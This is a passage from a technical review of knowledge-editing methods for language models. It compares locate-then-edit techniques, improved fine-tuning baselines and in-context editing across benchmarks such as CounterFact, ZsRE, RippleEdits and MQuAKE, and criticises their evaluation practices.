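Gangadhar and Stratos removed any fact that appeared in the test, but they drew the rest from the training portion of the same dataset. The training data therefore contains many sentences like those in the specificity test. A model may learn to preserve facts in that format without preserving the same facts in ordinary conversation.

The ZsRE results give some evidence of this. Unedited GPT-J answered 27.0% of the unrelated questions correctly, and the fine-tuned model answered 35.6%. Preserving old knowledge can't raise accuracy above the unedited model's, so the training must have taught the model something else, most likely how to answer questions in this style. Training only on the answers to the edits raised accuracy on these questions to 32.9%. Adding paraphrases lowered it to 29.9%, and adding the unedited facts then raised it by 5.7 points,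 so the edits and the added facts probably both taught the format. If specificity had stayed at 27.0%, the ZsRE score would have been about 52 instead of 62, barely ahead of MEMIT's 50.8.

On CounterFact, specificity stayed below the unedited model's, so nothing similar inflated the score. Taking the added facts from another source, or writing the neighbor questions in a new style, would be a good check. The third dataset in the paper, WikiRecent, contains facts that changed after July 2022, but its specificity questions and added facts both came from CounterFact. On WikiRecent, fine-tuning scored 68.5 and MEMIT 67.3.

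Zhu and colleagues had already tried mixing unmodified facts into the training, with little success. When they changed 512 facts in BERT's last layer, the mixing raised accuracy on the other facts only from 14.7% to 15.3%, and in two other layers it lowered accuracy. The model, weight limit and test all differed from Gangadhar and Stratos's, so it is hard to say why the idea later worked so well for them.

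### Did the specialized editors get the same help?

MEMIT had random prefixes and Wikipedia statistics, but no sentences from CounterFact, the dataset used for the test. Gangadhar and Stratos did give their added facts to one specialized editor, SWEA⊕OS, and its CounterFact score stayed at about 91.2. This is a useful control, but it doesn't show whether similar help would improve MEMIT. SWEA⊕OS changes the numbers that represent the subject's name, so its answers about other subjects don't change, and there is little unwanted change for extra facts to prevent. Gangadhar and Stratos didn't try the equivalent for MEMIT, which would be to compute C₀ partly from CounterFact sentences. SWEA⊕OS also beat their main fine-tuning result of 86.5.

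Fine-tuning also damaged the model's writing. Fluency, a measure that falls when text repeats itself, dropped from 622 to 352, while with MEMIT it was 620. Adding ordinary Wikipedia text to the training raised fluency to 609 and lowered the edit score by less than two points.

Fine-tuning with Wikipedia text did not, however, improve consistency, which measures how closely the model's free writing about a subject resembles articles about things that really have the new property, such as buildings in Rome. Consistency was 29.4 before editing, 29.2 after this fine-tuning and 40.1 after MEMIT. The fine-tuned model preferred the new answer when tested on it, but its longer texts seem to have reflected the change no more than before.

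Poor implementations have hurt the results of both fine-tuning and locate-then-edit methods. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli found that irregularities in ROME's code caused some edits to collapse the model, and that correcting the code prevented this. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) attributes fine-tuning's reputation as a weak baseline to similar flaws.

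### Does it help to know where the fact is?

Locate-then-edit is based on the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J got right. They traced each fact, used ROME to edit it at nine different layers, and checked whether edits worked better at the layers where tracing had found the fact.

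The tracing results did not predict whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, ROME's default in this experiment, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, some as late as layers 16 to 20, yet edits to the usual layers still worked.

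One weakness of this result is that ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Much of that 94.7% may just reflect the failure of the last layer, and tracing had little left to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they measured success on rewordings and neighbors. They also tried MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning, and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one the model already knew. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left plenty of room for tracing to help, but it never added more than 3.2 points, even for erasure, the task closest to unlearning.

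Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model gathers at other layers. If so, a successful edit is poor evidence that the model stored the fact at the edited layer, and ROME's good scores don't confirm the tracing results in the way Meng and colleagues thought.

Defenders of ROME can reply that it picked one layer using tracing results averaged over many facts, rather than tracing each fact before editing it. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact. The average also pointed to the feed-forward parts and the last token of the subject's name, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that ROME works best at that token. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues found that edits to late layers, where tracing showed little effect, were considerably worse.

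A result from Gangadhar and Stratos also favors tracing. When they fine-tuned only layers 3 to 5 of GPT-J, which are among those tracing had identified for MEMIT, the CounterFact score rose from 86.5 to 91.1. Part of the gain may have come from dropping LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer resources but had lowered their score on GPT-2 XL by 1.5 points. They didn't try the full method on any other group of layers, so the result doesn't show whether these layers work better than others.

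These replies support tracing as a rough guide to which part of a model to edit, but not as a necessary first step. A developer can find a good layer by trying several on a small sample, as Meng and colleagues did for their fine-tuning baselines. In GPT-2 XL, the best layers for those baselines were 0 and 1, far from the middle layers that tracing had identified. ROME's advantage on single edits probably comes more from its formula, which limits the effect on other keys, than from locating a particular fact. Some researchers already skip tracing. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests edits to moral judgments, applies ROME at a software toolkit's default layer.

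## Making thousands of edits with ordinary fine-tuning

Gangadhar and Stratos made fine-tuning competitive by changing the training data. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Wanli Yang, Fei Sun and colleagues identified another problem, the order of training. They examined the code of earlier fine-tuning baselines and found that it typically trained on one fact until the model had memorized it, then moved on to the next without returning to earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning instead makes several passes over the whole dataset and updates the weights on small batches of examples.

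They call the first order depth-first and the second breadth-first. Depth-first training is meant to imitate how edits arrive in practice, but they point out that real edits rarely arrive strictly one by one.

### Why the order matters

Training on one fact can undo another. Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at 0. It gets the first fact right when the weights add up to 2, and the second when the first weight is 3. Training on the first fact moves the weights to (1, 1). Training on the second then moves them to (3, 1), which add up to 4, so the model gets the first fact wrong again. If training keeps alternating between the facts, the weights pass through (2, 0), (3, 0), (2.5, −0.5) and (3, −0.5) and approach (3, −1), where the model gets both facts right.

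Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3-8B. They split 1,000 ZsRE facts into five groups and trained on one group after another. By the end, the model gave the new answer for 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first. After five passes over all the facts together, it gave the new answer for at least 97% of each group.

They then changed only the order of the updates for four fine-tuning methods, still updating the weights after each fact. In each cell below, the first number is for training on one fact at a time and the second is for making repeated passes. The last column is average accuracy on five general benchmarks, where the unedited model scores 57.3%.

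| Method | Reliability | Generalization | General abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 75.3 → 99.7 | 67.2 → 91.8 | 28.3 → 39.3 |
| AdaLoRA | 3.8 → 90.5 | 3.3 → 69.7 | 44.8 → 49.9 |
| RoseLoRA | 0.3 → 1.0 | 0.0 → 0.7 | 57.1 → 57.4 |
| FT-L | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 15.0 → 23.5 |

FT-M trains part of one layer on the whole answer, and AdaLoRA trains small matrices added to the model. Both improved greatly, including on two other models. RoseLoRA lets so few weights change that the model learned almost nothing in either order.

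FT-L, a version of the constrained fine-tuning that did worse than ROME, failed for a different reason. It trains only on the last token of the answer, so if the new answer is "Horacio Coppola", it doesn't train the model to begin with "Horacio". Constrained fine-tuning scored 99% for reliability in the ROME paper partly because an edit there only had to make the new answer more probable than the old one, whereas here the model had to write the answer out.

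Repeated passes didn't repair most of the damage to general abilities, so Yang and colleagues updated the weights on batches of facts. An update based on one fact pushes the weights in a direction specific to that fact, and averaging over a batch cancels much of that effect. Larger batches raised FT-M's general abilities above AdaLoRA's but slightly reduced generalization.

### Almost any layer will do

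The choice of layer in fine-tuning baselines had also come from locate-then-edit research. To test it, Yang and colleagues trained 160 different parts of Llama-3-8B separately, each on 1,000 ZsRE facts. In each of the model's 32 layers, they tried the whole layer, the attention part, the feed-forward part, and each of two matrices within the feed-forward part.

Reliability was close to perfect almost everywhere in the model, which fits Hase and colleagues' finding that an edit can succeed far from where tracing locates the fact. The choice of where to edit mattered more for generalization and general abilities. Generalization was best in early layers, roughly 3 to 8, and when larger parts of a layer could change. General abilities were best preserved in later layers and when only one matrix could change.

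Yang and colleagues prioritized general abilities because they reasoned that extra training data could improve generalization. For Llama-3-8B they chose a single matrix in layer 22, of the same kind that ROME and MEMIT edit, although MEMIT usually edits layers 4 to 8 in this model. They chose the same kind of matrix in layer 6 for Qwen2.5-7B and all of layer 23 for Mistral-7B.

The resulting method, LocFT-BF, applies ordinary fine-tuning to one part of the model, using batches and repeated passes. It needs no Wikipedia statistics or tracing.

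### Letting the model finish its answer

Largely the same team had already shown in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) that the usual tests made editing look much better than it was. They identified two main causes. One is teacher forcing, in which the tester gives the model the question and the correct answer together and reads off its prediction for every token of the answer in a single pass (*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, 2026).

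Suppose the correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model would have begun with "Albert". The test marks that word wrong but then supplies "Wilhelm", from which the model can easily predict "Conrad" and "Röntgen". The model gets two-thirds of the credit, even though on its own it would have answered "Albert Einstein".

The other cause is that testers cut off the model's answer at the length of the correct answer, so they never see what the model would have written next.

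Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering datasets, and used editing to correct the ones a model got wrong. Six methods, making one edit at a time to Llama-2-7B, succeeded on an average of 38.5% of the questions, compared with about 96% under the usual test. The next table shows how the scores fell on 3,000 of the questions with Llama-3-8B. Each row adds one change to the row above. WISE is a specialized editor that stores new facts in a side memory.

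| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, partial credit, answer cut to length | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 |
| The model continues from its own words | 100.0 | 96.7 | 92.9 | 76.5 |
| A language model judges the answer as a whole | 100.0 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 70.0 |
| The answer runs until the model stops | 20.2 | 47.8 | 46.1 | 4.6 |
| The prompt includes task instructions | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 |

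Cutting off the answer inflated the scores far more than teacher forcing did. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept going. One kept repeating Röntgen's name, and another correctly answered "April 1st" but added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". This lowered fine-tuning's score the most, from 100% to 20%. Instructions in the prompt helped the models stop.

Yang and colleagues also applied 1,000 edits one after another to each of three models. Even with depth-first fine-tuning, FT-M's reliability averaged 40.5% under the stricter test, compared with about 2.8% for the specialized methods. But FT-M destroyed much of the models' other knowledge, leaving specificity at 20% on Mistral-7B, 7% on Llama-2-7B and below 1% on Llama-3-8B.

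The team used this stricter test for LocFT-BF. Earlier editing code had caused the rambling by leaving the end-of-answer marker out of the training data. The team added the marker for every method they compared, so the fix gave LocFT-BF no advantage over the others.

### From 3,000 edits to 100,000

These are Yang and colleagues' results for 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. RLEdit trains a second network to compute the weight changes, and UltraEdit calculates them with a formula.

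| Method | ZsRE reliability | ZsRE generalization | CounterFact reliability | CounterFact generalization | General abilities after ZsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | – | – | – | 57.3 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 71.9 | 48.5 | 25.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 94.3 | 39.9 | 54.7 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 | 59.4 | 65.3 | 33.2 | 57.4 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 | 22.7 | 68.3 | 31.2 | 55.9 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 99.7 | 33.2 | 57.0 |

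LocFT-BF always had the highest reliability across three models and three datasets, beating the runner-up by an average of 33.7 points. On ZsRE, it took 0.27 seconds per edit, compared with 12.3 seconds for AlphaEdit.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, AlphaEdit's reliability on ZsRE was only 3.3% on Mistral-7B and 2.7% on Qwen2.5-7B. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which promotes its own specialized editor, also reports that AlphaEdit scored zero on a Mistral model after 20,000 edits, so the low scores may not be due to a bad setup by Yang and colleagues.

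Yang and colleagues then raised the number of ZsRE edits to 100,000. On Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, LocFT-BF kept near-perfect reliability and the models kept their general abilities. With RLEdit and UltraEdit, general abilities fell sharply after 20,000 edits. LocFT-BF also worked on Qwen2.5-72B, a model about ten times the usual size in editing research. After 100,000 edits, that model gave the new answer to 99.8% of the original questions and 57.6% of the rewordings, and its general-ability score fell from 64.8% to 62.5%.

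The main weakness of ordinary fine-tuning is generalization to reworded questions. With 1,000 edits, generalization was 83.4% on the 7B Qwen model but below 70% on the 72B one. In the largest test, more than two-fifths of the edits failed on reworded questions.

### How much of the lead comes from the setup?

LocFT-BF also did poorly on CounterFact's rewordings, which are the original sentence with irrelevant text in front. On Llama-3-8B it scored 33.2% against MEMIT's 48.5%, and on Qwen2.5-7B it scored 11.8% against 40.9%. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both train with random text in front of each edit. When Yang and colleagues gave LocFT-BF five copies of every edit with irrelevant text in front, its scores rose to 50.9% and 44.9%, slightly above MEMIT's. In reaching 48.5%, MEMIT had also ruined the Llama model, whose score for general abilities dropped to 19.3%.

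On Llama, the choice of software mattered even more than the added data. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in LlamaFactory, a popular fine-tuning toolkit, apparently without the extra copies. Generalization on CounterFact rose from 33.2% to 71.5% on Llama-3-8B and from 11.8% to 41.8% on Qwen2.5-7B. They suspect the cause is low-level differences, such as whether the program averages the error over tokens or over whole examples. A change of toolkit can more than double a score, so one poor result from a fine-tuning baseline is weak evidence that fine-tuning works badly.

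A more serious objection is that LocFT-BF revisits old edits, while sequential editors process each edit only once. Yang and colleagues propose adding each new edit to a growing list and fine-tuning on the whole list again, or waiting until a small batch of edits has built up. At 0.27 seconds per edit, training on 3,000 edits together takes about 14 minutes. If the edits arrived one at a time and each triggered a new run on the full list, the total would be about 14 days. Retraining after every 100 edits would take about three and a half hours in total.

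Some researchers insist on the harder condition, updating exactly one fact per step. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) leaves several rival editors out of its main tables because those editors don't support it. That restriction seems artificial for a company that corrects its model once a week. It would matter more if corrections had to take effect within seconds, or if the company couldn't keep the list of old edits.

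Seeing all the facts together can't explain the whole lead. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, MEMIT did best when it received all its edits in one batch, but no method in that test got above 30% with 1,000 edits. FT-M got much worse as its batches grew, the opposite of what happened in the later experiment. Training in the earlier experiment never returned to a finished batch, so large batches probably help only when training also makes repeated passes over the edits.

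The sweep over 160 locations gave LocFT-BF some advantage too. Yang and colleagues chose its location using the same models as the main comparison and one of its datasets. For the other methods, they tuned only the batch size and kept the original code's other settings, including the layers. The advantage can't explain the gap in reliability, since nearly every location gave almost perfect reliability, but it may have raised LocFT-BF's scores on generalization and general abilities.

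The larger Qwen models are a partial check because Yang and colleagues reused the editing location from the 7B model instead of searching again. They also tried their default rule of fine-tuning one matrix in a fairly late layer on a different type of Qwen model, using 1,000 QAEdit questions. Reliability was 96.3%, and the general-abilities score fell from 47.1% to 45.6%, but generalization was only 40.7%.

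Restricting training to one part of the model was essential for Llama and Mistral. Ordinary fine-tuning of every weight on ZsRE lowered Llama-3-8B's general-ability score to 40.4% and Mistral-7B's from 44.8% to 16.1%. Yang and colleagues call full fine-tuning too destructive to use, but on Qwen2.5-7B it did no measurable harm on ZsRE and generalized better than LocFT-BF (84.7% against 75.7% in the same toolkit).

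### Edits written as paragraphs

All these edits replace one short answer with another. Real corrections may come as a paragraph of text, and researchers have built specialized editors for that case. Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, found that fine-tuning had performed worse than these editors largely because of bad settings.

The experiments varied whether training covered the whole answer or only the final token, whether it changed one layer or all of them, which part of a layer it changed, and whether the text used the model's normal chat format. The best combination, FT-UKE, trains one feed-forward matrix in one layer on the whole answer, in the chat format.

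The table gives their results on Llama-3-8B for two datasets of about 1,000 edits each, applied one at a time. The scores are ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording. For unrelated questions, ROUGE-L compares the model's answers before and after the edit. UnKE and AnyEdit are the editors made for long text.

| Method | AKEW: original | AKEW: reworded | AKEW: unrelated | UnKEBench: original | UnKEBench: reworded | UnKEBench: unrelated |
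|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 31.4 | 15.9 | 55.7 | 29.8 | 28.5 | 60.4 |
| UnKE | 98.0 | 34.1 | 43.3 | 93.3 | 79.3 | 53.9 |
| AnyEdit | 100.0 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 99.5 | 77.6 | 60.2 |
| FT-UKE | 100.0 | 65.5 | 48.5 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 50.0 |

FT-UKE's advantage is on reworded questions. It did not always preserve unrelated answers best, and AnyEdit was clearly better at this on UnKEBench. MEMIT changed unrelated answers least, but it largely failed to make the edits.

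The choice of training tokens made the biggest difference. With the same matrix and the chat format, training on only the final token cut the overall ROUGE-L score on AKEW from 71.3 to 21.6. FT-L, which also trains on only the final token, scored 13.1 on the original AKEW questions in AnyEdit's paper, while FT-UKE scores 100 on those questions.

Xiong and colleagues chose their settings on the same model and dataset on which they then reported results, which favors FT-UKE on AKEW. The same settings also gave FT-UKE the best overall results on UnKEBench and on Qwen2.5-7B, so its lead didn't come only from fitting the settings to one model and dataset. FT-UKE's rewording scores on UnKEBench also beat the higher figures that AnyEdit's creators had published. When Xiong and colleagues made up to 100 edits at once on AKEW, FT-UKE's average lead grew from 6.8 to 10.8 points. Their version of AdaLoRA,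 which had nearly matched FT-UKE on single edits, almost completely failed with that many edits at once.

### Did other facts change?

In the LocFT-BF experiments, Yang and colleagues measured the average score on five general benchmarks instead of specificity, because they consider it a more direct and rigorous test of harm. The average is a good way to detect a broken model, but it would miss many wrong facts. If an edit that makes the model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome also made it say the Louvre is there, its scores in school mathematics and translation wouldn't change.

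Xiong and colleagues' results show that a general exam can miss changes in a model's answers. After single edits on AKEW, no method lowered accuracy on a sample of MMLU questions by more than 1.2 points. But the model's answers to unrelated questions before and after the edit differed more, with similarity in meaning falling by 17 to 23 points on a 100-point scale. Some of those changes must be harmless differences in wording, since any new phrasing lowers the score, but the exam couldn't have detected the harmful ones.

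LocFT-BF's high general scores don't establish its specificity. It trains on thousands of new answers but, unlike Gangadhar and Stratos's method, not on facts that should stay the same. Testing the edited models on CounterFact's neighbor questions would be an easy and informative check. *KLOD* (2026) uses LocFT-BF's training procedure with a new objective meant to protect other knowledge.

### The baseline in later papers

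*KLOD* also uses LocFT-BF as a baseline, with the same layer, batch size and number of passes, so that only the objective differs. Several other papers from 2026 still compare specialized editors with older forms of fine-tuning. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses FT-L, but reports scores both with and without teacher forcing. The baseline in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) is again depth-first, since it trains a new set of added matrices for each edit and merges them into the model before the next. *LadderEdit* (2026) describes fine-tuning as a "simple lower-bound baseline".

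Ma and colleagues make the strongest case for a specialized method. They studied UltraEdit, which rescales the numbers it uses for each edit by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation:

z̃ = (z − m) / σ

Here z combines the layer's input for the edit with the direction in which the layer's output should change, and m and σ summarize all the edits so far. These estimates become more accurate as edits accumulate. Removing the rescaling made performance collapse. With rescaling, early edits helped later ones, the reverse of what happens in depth-first fine-tuning. The paper's own editor, StableEdit, adds a warm-up on a few edits and a more thorough form of rescaling.

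Ma and colleagues made 20,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B and reported reliability scores of 90.6% for StableEdit, 90.1% for UltraEdit and 18.5% for fine-tuning. But their fine-tuning baseline was the older constrained kind, and they didn't include LocFT-BF. UltraEdit's score is also very hard to reconcile with the 34.9% that Yang and colleagues measured after only 3,000 edits. The most likely reason is a difference in scoring. The unedited model already gets 36.8% on Ma and colleagues' test, which suggests that the test gives partial credit.

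Ma and colleagues tested more edits, up to two million. After 500,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, drawn from a dataset of real changes to Wikipedia, StableEdit's reliability was 72.4%. StableEdit handles each edit once and takes 0.10 seconds per edit, so it may still be the better choice for a fast and endless stream. To find out, someone would have to run both methods on the same stream, with the same test and the same limit on computing time.

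One recent result does favor MEMIT over fine-tuning. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that can fill in text in any order rather than only from left to right. In one test, constrained fine-tuning and an adapted MEMIT each succeeded on 60% of the edits, with roughly similar side effects. MEMIT's edits carried over to 36% of rewordings, compared with 21% for fine-tuning. This matches the earlier result from the ROME paper, but the experiment doesn't test how much fine-tuning would have improved with better training data.

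### Whether edits survive further training

Developers often fine-tune a model for a new task after correcting its facts. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects edits made with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND, an older editor that uses a second network. The study compared 254 combinations of model, editor, number of edits and later training.

The table shows reliability after 1,000 ZsRE edits, measured before and after training the models on commonsense reasoning questions. LoRA trains small added matrices, while full fine-tuning changes every weight.

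| Model and editor | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| Llama-2, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama-2, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

On Llama-2, the later training removed about half or more of AlphaEdit's edits, even though it was unrelated to the edited facts. Cheng and colleagues suspect these edits are fragile because they lie in directions the model hardly uses, so later training can disturb those directions without hurting performance on the new task.

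When further training erases an edit, the model sometimes gives a new answer instead of returning to the original one. In one case, an edit had changed a person's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, and the model later answered "London". The edits that remained tended to have common words as their answers, such as "English" or "piano".

This fragility can be useful, because later training might remove a malicious edit. Cheng and colleagues report that training only the edited layers, or only the other layers, removes more edits than training all of them. That finding is doubtful, because the reliability they give for Llama-2 with AlphaEdit after training all layers (98.0% with 100 edits and 90.55% with 1,000) exactly matches their main results for GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. Their main results for Llama-2 are between 48% and 66%, depending on the type of training and the number of edits.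 If someone copied the wrong numbers, training all layers removes roughly as many edits as training some of them, or more.

Cheng and colleagues didn't test edits made by fine-tuning, but those are probably fragile too, because in Yang and colleagues' depth-first training, later facts overwrote half of the first group. A developer who has kept the list of edits could mix them into the data for the new task, which would add little computation to training.

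## Stating the new fact in the prompt

The simplest way to make a model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome is to write "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of Rome" above the user's question. Researchers call this in-context editing. It needs no training and works even on a model that the developer can reach only through another company's interface. Deleting the sentence undoes the edit exactly.

The difficulty is getting the model to use the fact only where it applies. In *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023) tried a bare sentence like this on GPT-J with the CounterFact dataset. The model preferred the new answer on 91.0% of rewordings, but it preferred the correct answer on only 37.9% of questions about neighbors, which is like often placing the Louvre in Rome too.

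### Examples of when to ignore the fact

Their remedy, IKE (in-context knowledge editing), puts up to 32 worked examples before the new fact. An eighth of the examples repeat a fact, three-eighths apply it to a reworded prompt, and half ask about something else and keep the original answer. Here is a much shorter prompt in the same format, with examples from a CounterFact record that changes an actress's native language from French to English.

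> New Fact: The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. Prompt: The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English.
>
> New Fact: The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. Prompt: Danielle Darrieux, a native English.
>
> New Fact: The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. Prompt: The native language of Montesquieu is French.
>
> New Fact: The Eiffel Tower is in the city of Rome. Prompt: The Louvre is in the city of

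The model should continue with "Paris". These are the results on CounterFact:

| Model and method | Score | Reliability | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, fact alone | 63.3 | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 |
| GPT-J, IKE | 89.6 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 91.5 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 78.5 |
| OPT-175B, fact alone | 58.1 | 99.6 | 94.1 | 32.3 |
| OPT-175B, IKE | 94.1 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 85.1 |

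IKE performed nearly as well as ROME without changing any weights. It did better on the larger model, whereas stating only the new fact in the prompt did slightly worse there. The examples that keep the original answer matter most, since removing them lowered specificity on GPT-J to 11.5.

IKE had some help because it took its examples from the training portion of CounterFact, the dataset used for the test, and picked the ones most similar to each edit. With randomly chosen examples, its specificity fell to 45.0. Zheng and colleagues also tried 100 cases in which the new fact came from a longer Wikipedia text. On the neighbors, IKE's lead over the fact alone shrank from 39 points to 9 (73 against 64). On the target questions, where both had been almost perfect with short facts, IKE scored 75 and the fact alone 65.

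Researchers are still refining this approach. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) adds step-by-step reasoning to the examples, and *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to balance reliability, generalization, and specificity.

### Facts that should change along with the edit

If an edit gives a person a different mother, the person's siblings should change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests for such consequences. The abstract lists 5,000 edits, but the three groups in the paper add up to 4,000: 2,000 recent additions to the public database Wikidata, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 false facts about popular ones. Each edit comes with about 19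 to 27 questions on average, for a total of roughly 98,000.

The questions fall under six criteria. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | What the model should now answer |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's sibling is Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
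| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

Cohen and colleagues compared ROME, MEMIT and MEND against a one-sentence prompt. The prompt had no examples, and it began with "Imagine that" because many of the new facts contradict what the models had learned.

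The three editors averaged between 38 and 66 points, depending on the model and the group of edits. The prompt did best overall. On the false facts about random subjects, it scored 82.5 on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, where ROME scored 48.7, and 81.0 on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, where ROME scored 58.3. GPT-3, whose weights the researchers couldn't edit, scored 90.3 with the prompt. Across all three groups, the prompt beat ROME by an average of 29 points on LLaMA and more than 10 on GPT-NeoX.

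The prompted model's failures were also less misleading. In a sample of 200 wrong answers from LLaMA, the prompted model declined to answer in 71% of cases and produced a wrong name or unrelated text in 18%. For ROME, the figures were 45% and 34.5%.

These scores cover only edits that worked, and only questions whose original answers the model knew. Cohen and colleagues left out the prompt's results on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J because at most 20% of the edits in each group were testable, so the published averages don't show how often a bare sentence has no effect on a weak model. The filter can also distort comparisons between editors or models. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, 44% of MEMIT's edits passed on a Llama-3 model and 99% on a Qwen2.5 model, so the two models' scores describe quite different sets of edits.

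These models are all several generations old. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) repeated the test with the same 100 edits for every method and checked that each edit had been applied. Singh's own editor, INLAY, stores new answers outside the model and raises the scores of their tokens when a question seems to match.

| Method | GPT-J | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
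| Unedited | 7.4 | 15.2 |
| ROME | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 14.1 | 16.8 |
| WISE | 34.3 | 14.2 |
| INLAY | 22.5 | 28.7 |
| Retrieved fact in the prompt | 39.6 | 43.8 |

Stating the new fact in the prompt again scored highest, and Singh had no incentive to favor it over INLAY. On Qwen2.5-7B, ROME and WISE scored slightly below the unedited model. WISE's scores are less comparable because it had to accumulate its edits, while the other methods were reset before each one. Even the best method scored below 50%, so it failed on most of the consequences.

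### Questions that chain several facts

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains of reasoning. In one example, one edit makes James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E*, and another moves the University of Glasgow to Beijing. Watt worked for that university, so the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator now has its headquarters in Beijing. The benchmark has 9,218 sets of questions like this, each chaining two to four facts, and another 1,868 based on real changes between 2021 and 2023.

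Unedited GPT-J correctly answered 40.5% of the questions in a 3,000-item sample. After editing with MEMIT, it recalled 96.2% of the new facts but answered only 7.0% of the chained questions. With ROME, the figures were 88.3% and 7.4%. Letting the model write out its reasoning raised the scores on chained questions to 11.8% for MEMIT and 19.9% for ROME.

Zhong and colleagues proposed a simple alternative, MeLLo, which keeps the new facts in a searchable list and leaves the model alone. It works through a question in a loop:

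1. The model writes the next sub-question, such as "Who created *WALL-E*?"
2. It answers from its own knowledge: Andrew Stanton.
3. A search program fetches the most similar fact from the list.
4. The model checks whether that fact contradicts its answer. If so, it switches to James Watt.

The table shows accuracy on chained questions as the number of items edited at once grows. MEMIT's scores include written reasoning.

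| Method | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 11.8 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| MeLLo, GPT-J | 38.9 | 20.3 | 15.6 | 14.2 |
| MeLLo, GPT-3.5 | 52.1 | 35.3 | 31.8 | 30.9 |

MeLLo did much better than MEMIT, but its accuracy on GPT-J fell by almost half once the list covered 100 items. On the real changes, where each chain contains only one edit, MeLLo on GPT-3.5 still scored 85.5% when the list covered all 1,868 items.

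Early results on the 3,000-item sample should be read with some caution. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that 998 of the answers became wrong when all the edits were applied together, because an edit meant for one question changed the answer to another. Zhong and colleagues corrected the sample in September 2024, and the scores above come from the corrected version of their paper.

A system like MeLLo also has to detect when no listed fact is relevant. Singh's first version of such a loop stopped whenever it found no stored fact for a step, and it scored 5.0%, compared with 22.5% from asking the whole question at once. Most chains mix one edited fact with ordinary ones. When Singh let the model use its own knowledge for steps with no stored fact, accuracy rose to 47.5%.

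A newer experiment complicates the case against changing weights. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, taught Qwen3-32B realistic new facts, such as a company's new chief executive. They then asked questions that depended on those facts, which the model had to answer without written reasoning. It got only 3.0% to 4.3% right after editing with the locate-then-edit methods ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, but 86.5% after ordinary fine-tuning on reworded questions. The low scores therefore seem to come from locate-then-edit methods, not from changing weights in general. Fine-tuning was much weaker when a question combined two or three new facts, at 36.5%.

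### Finding one fact among half a million

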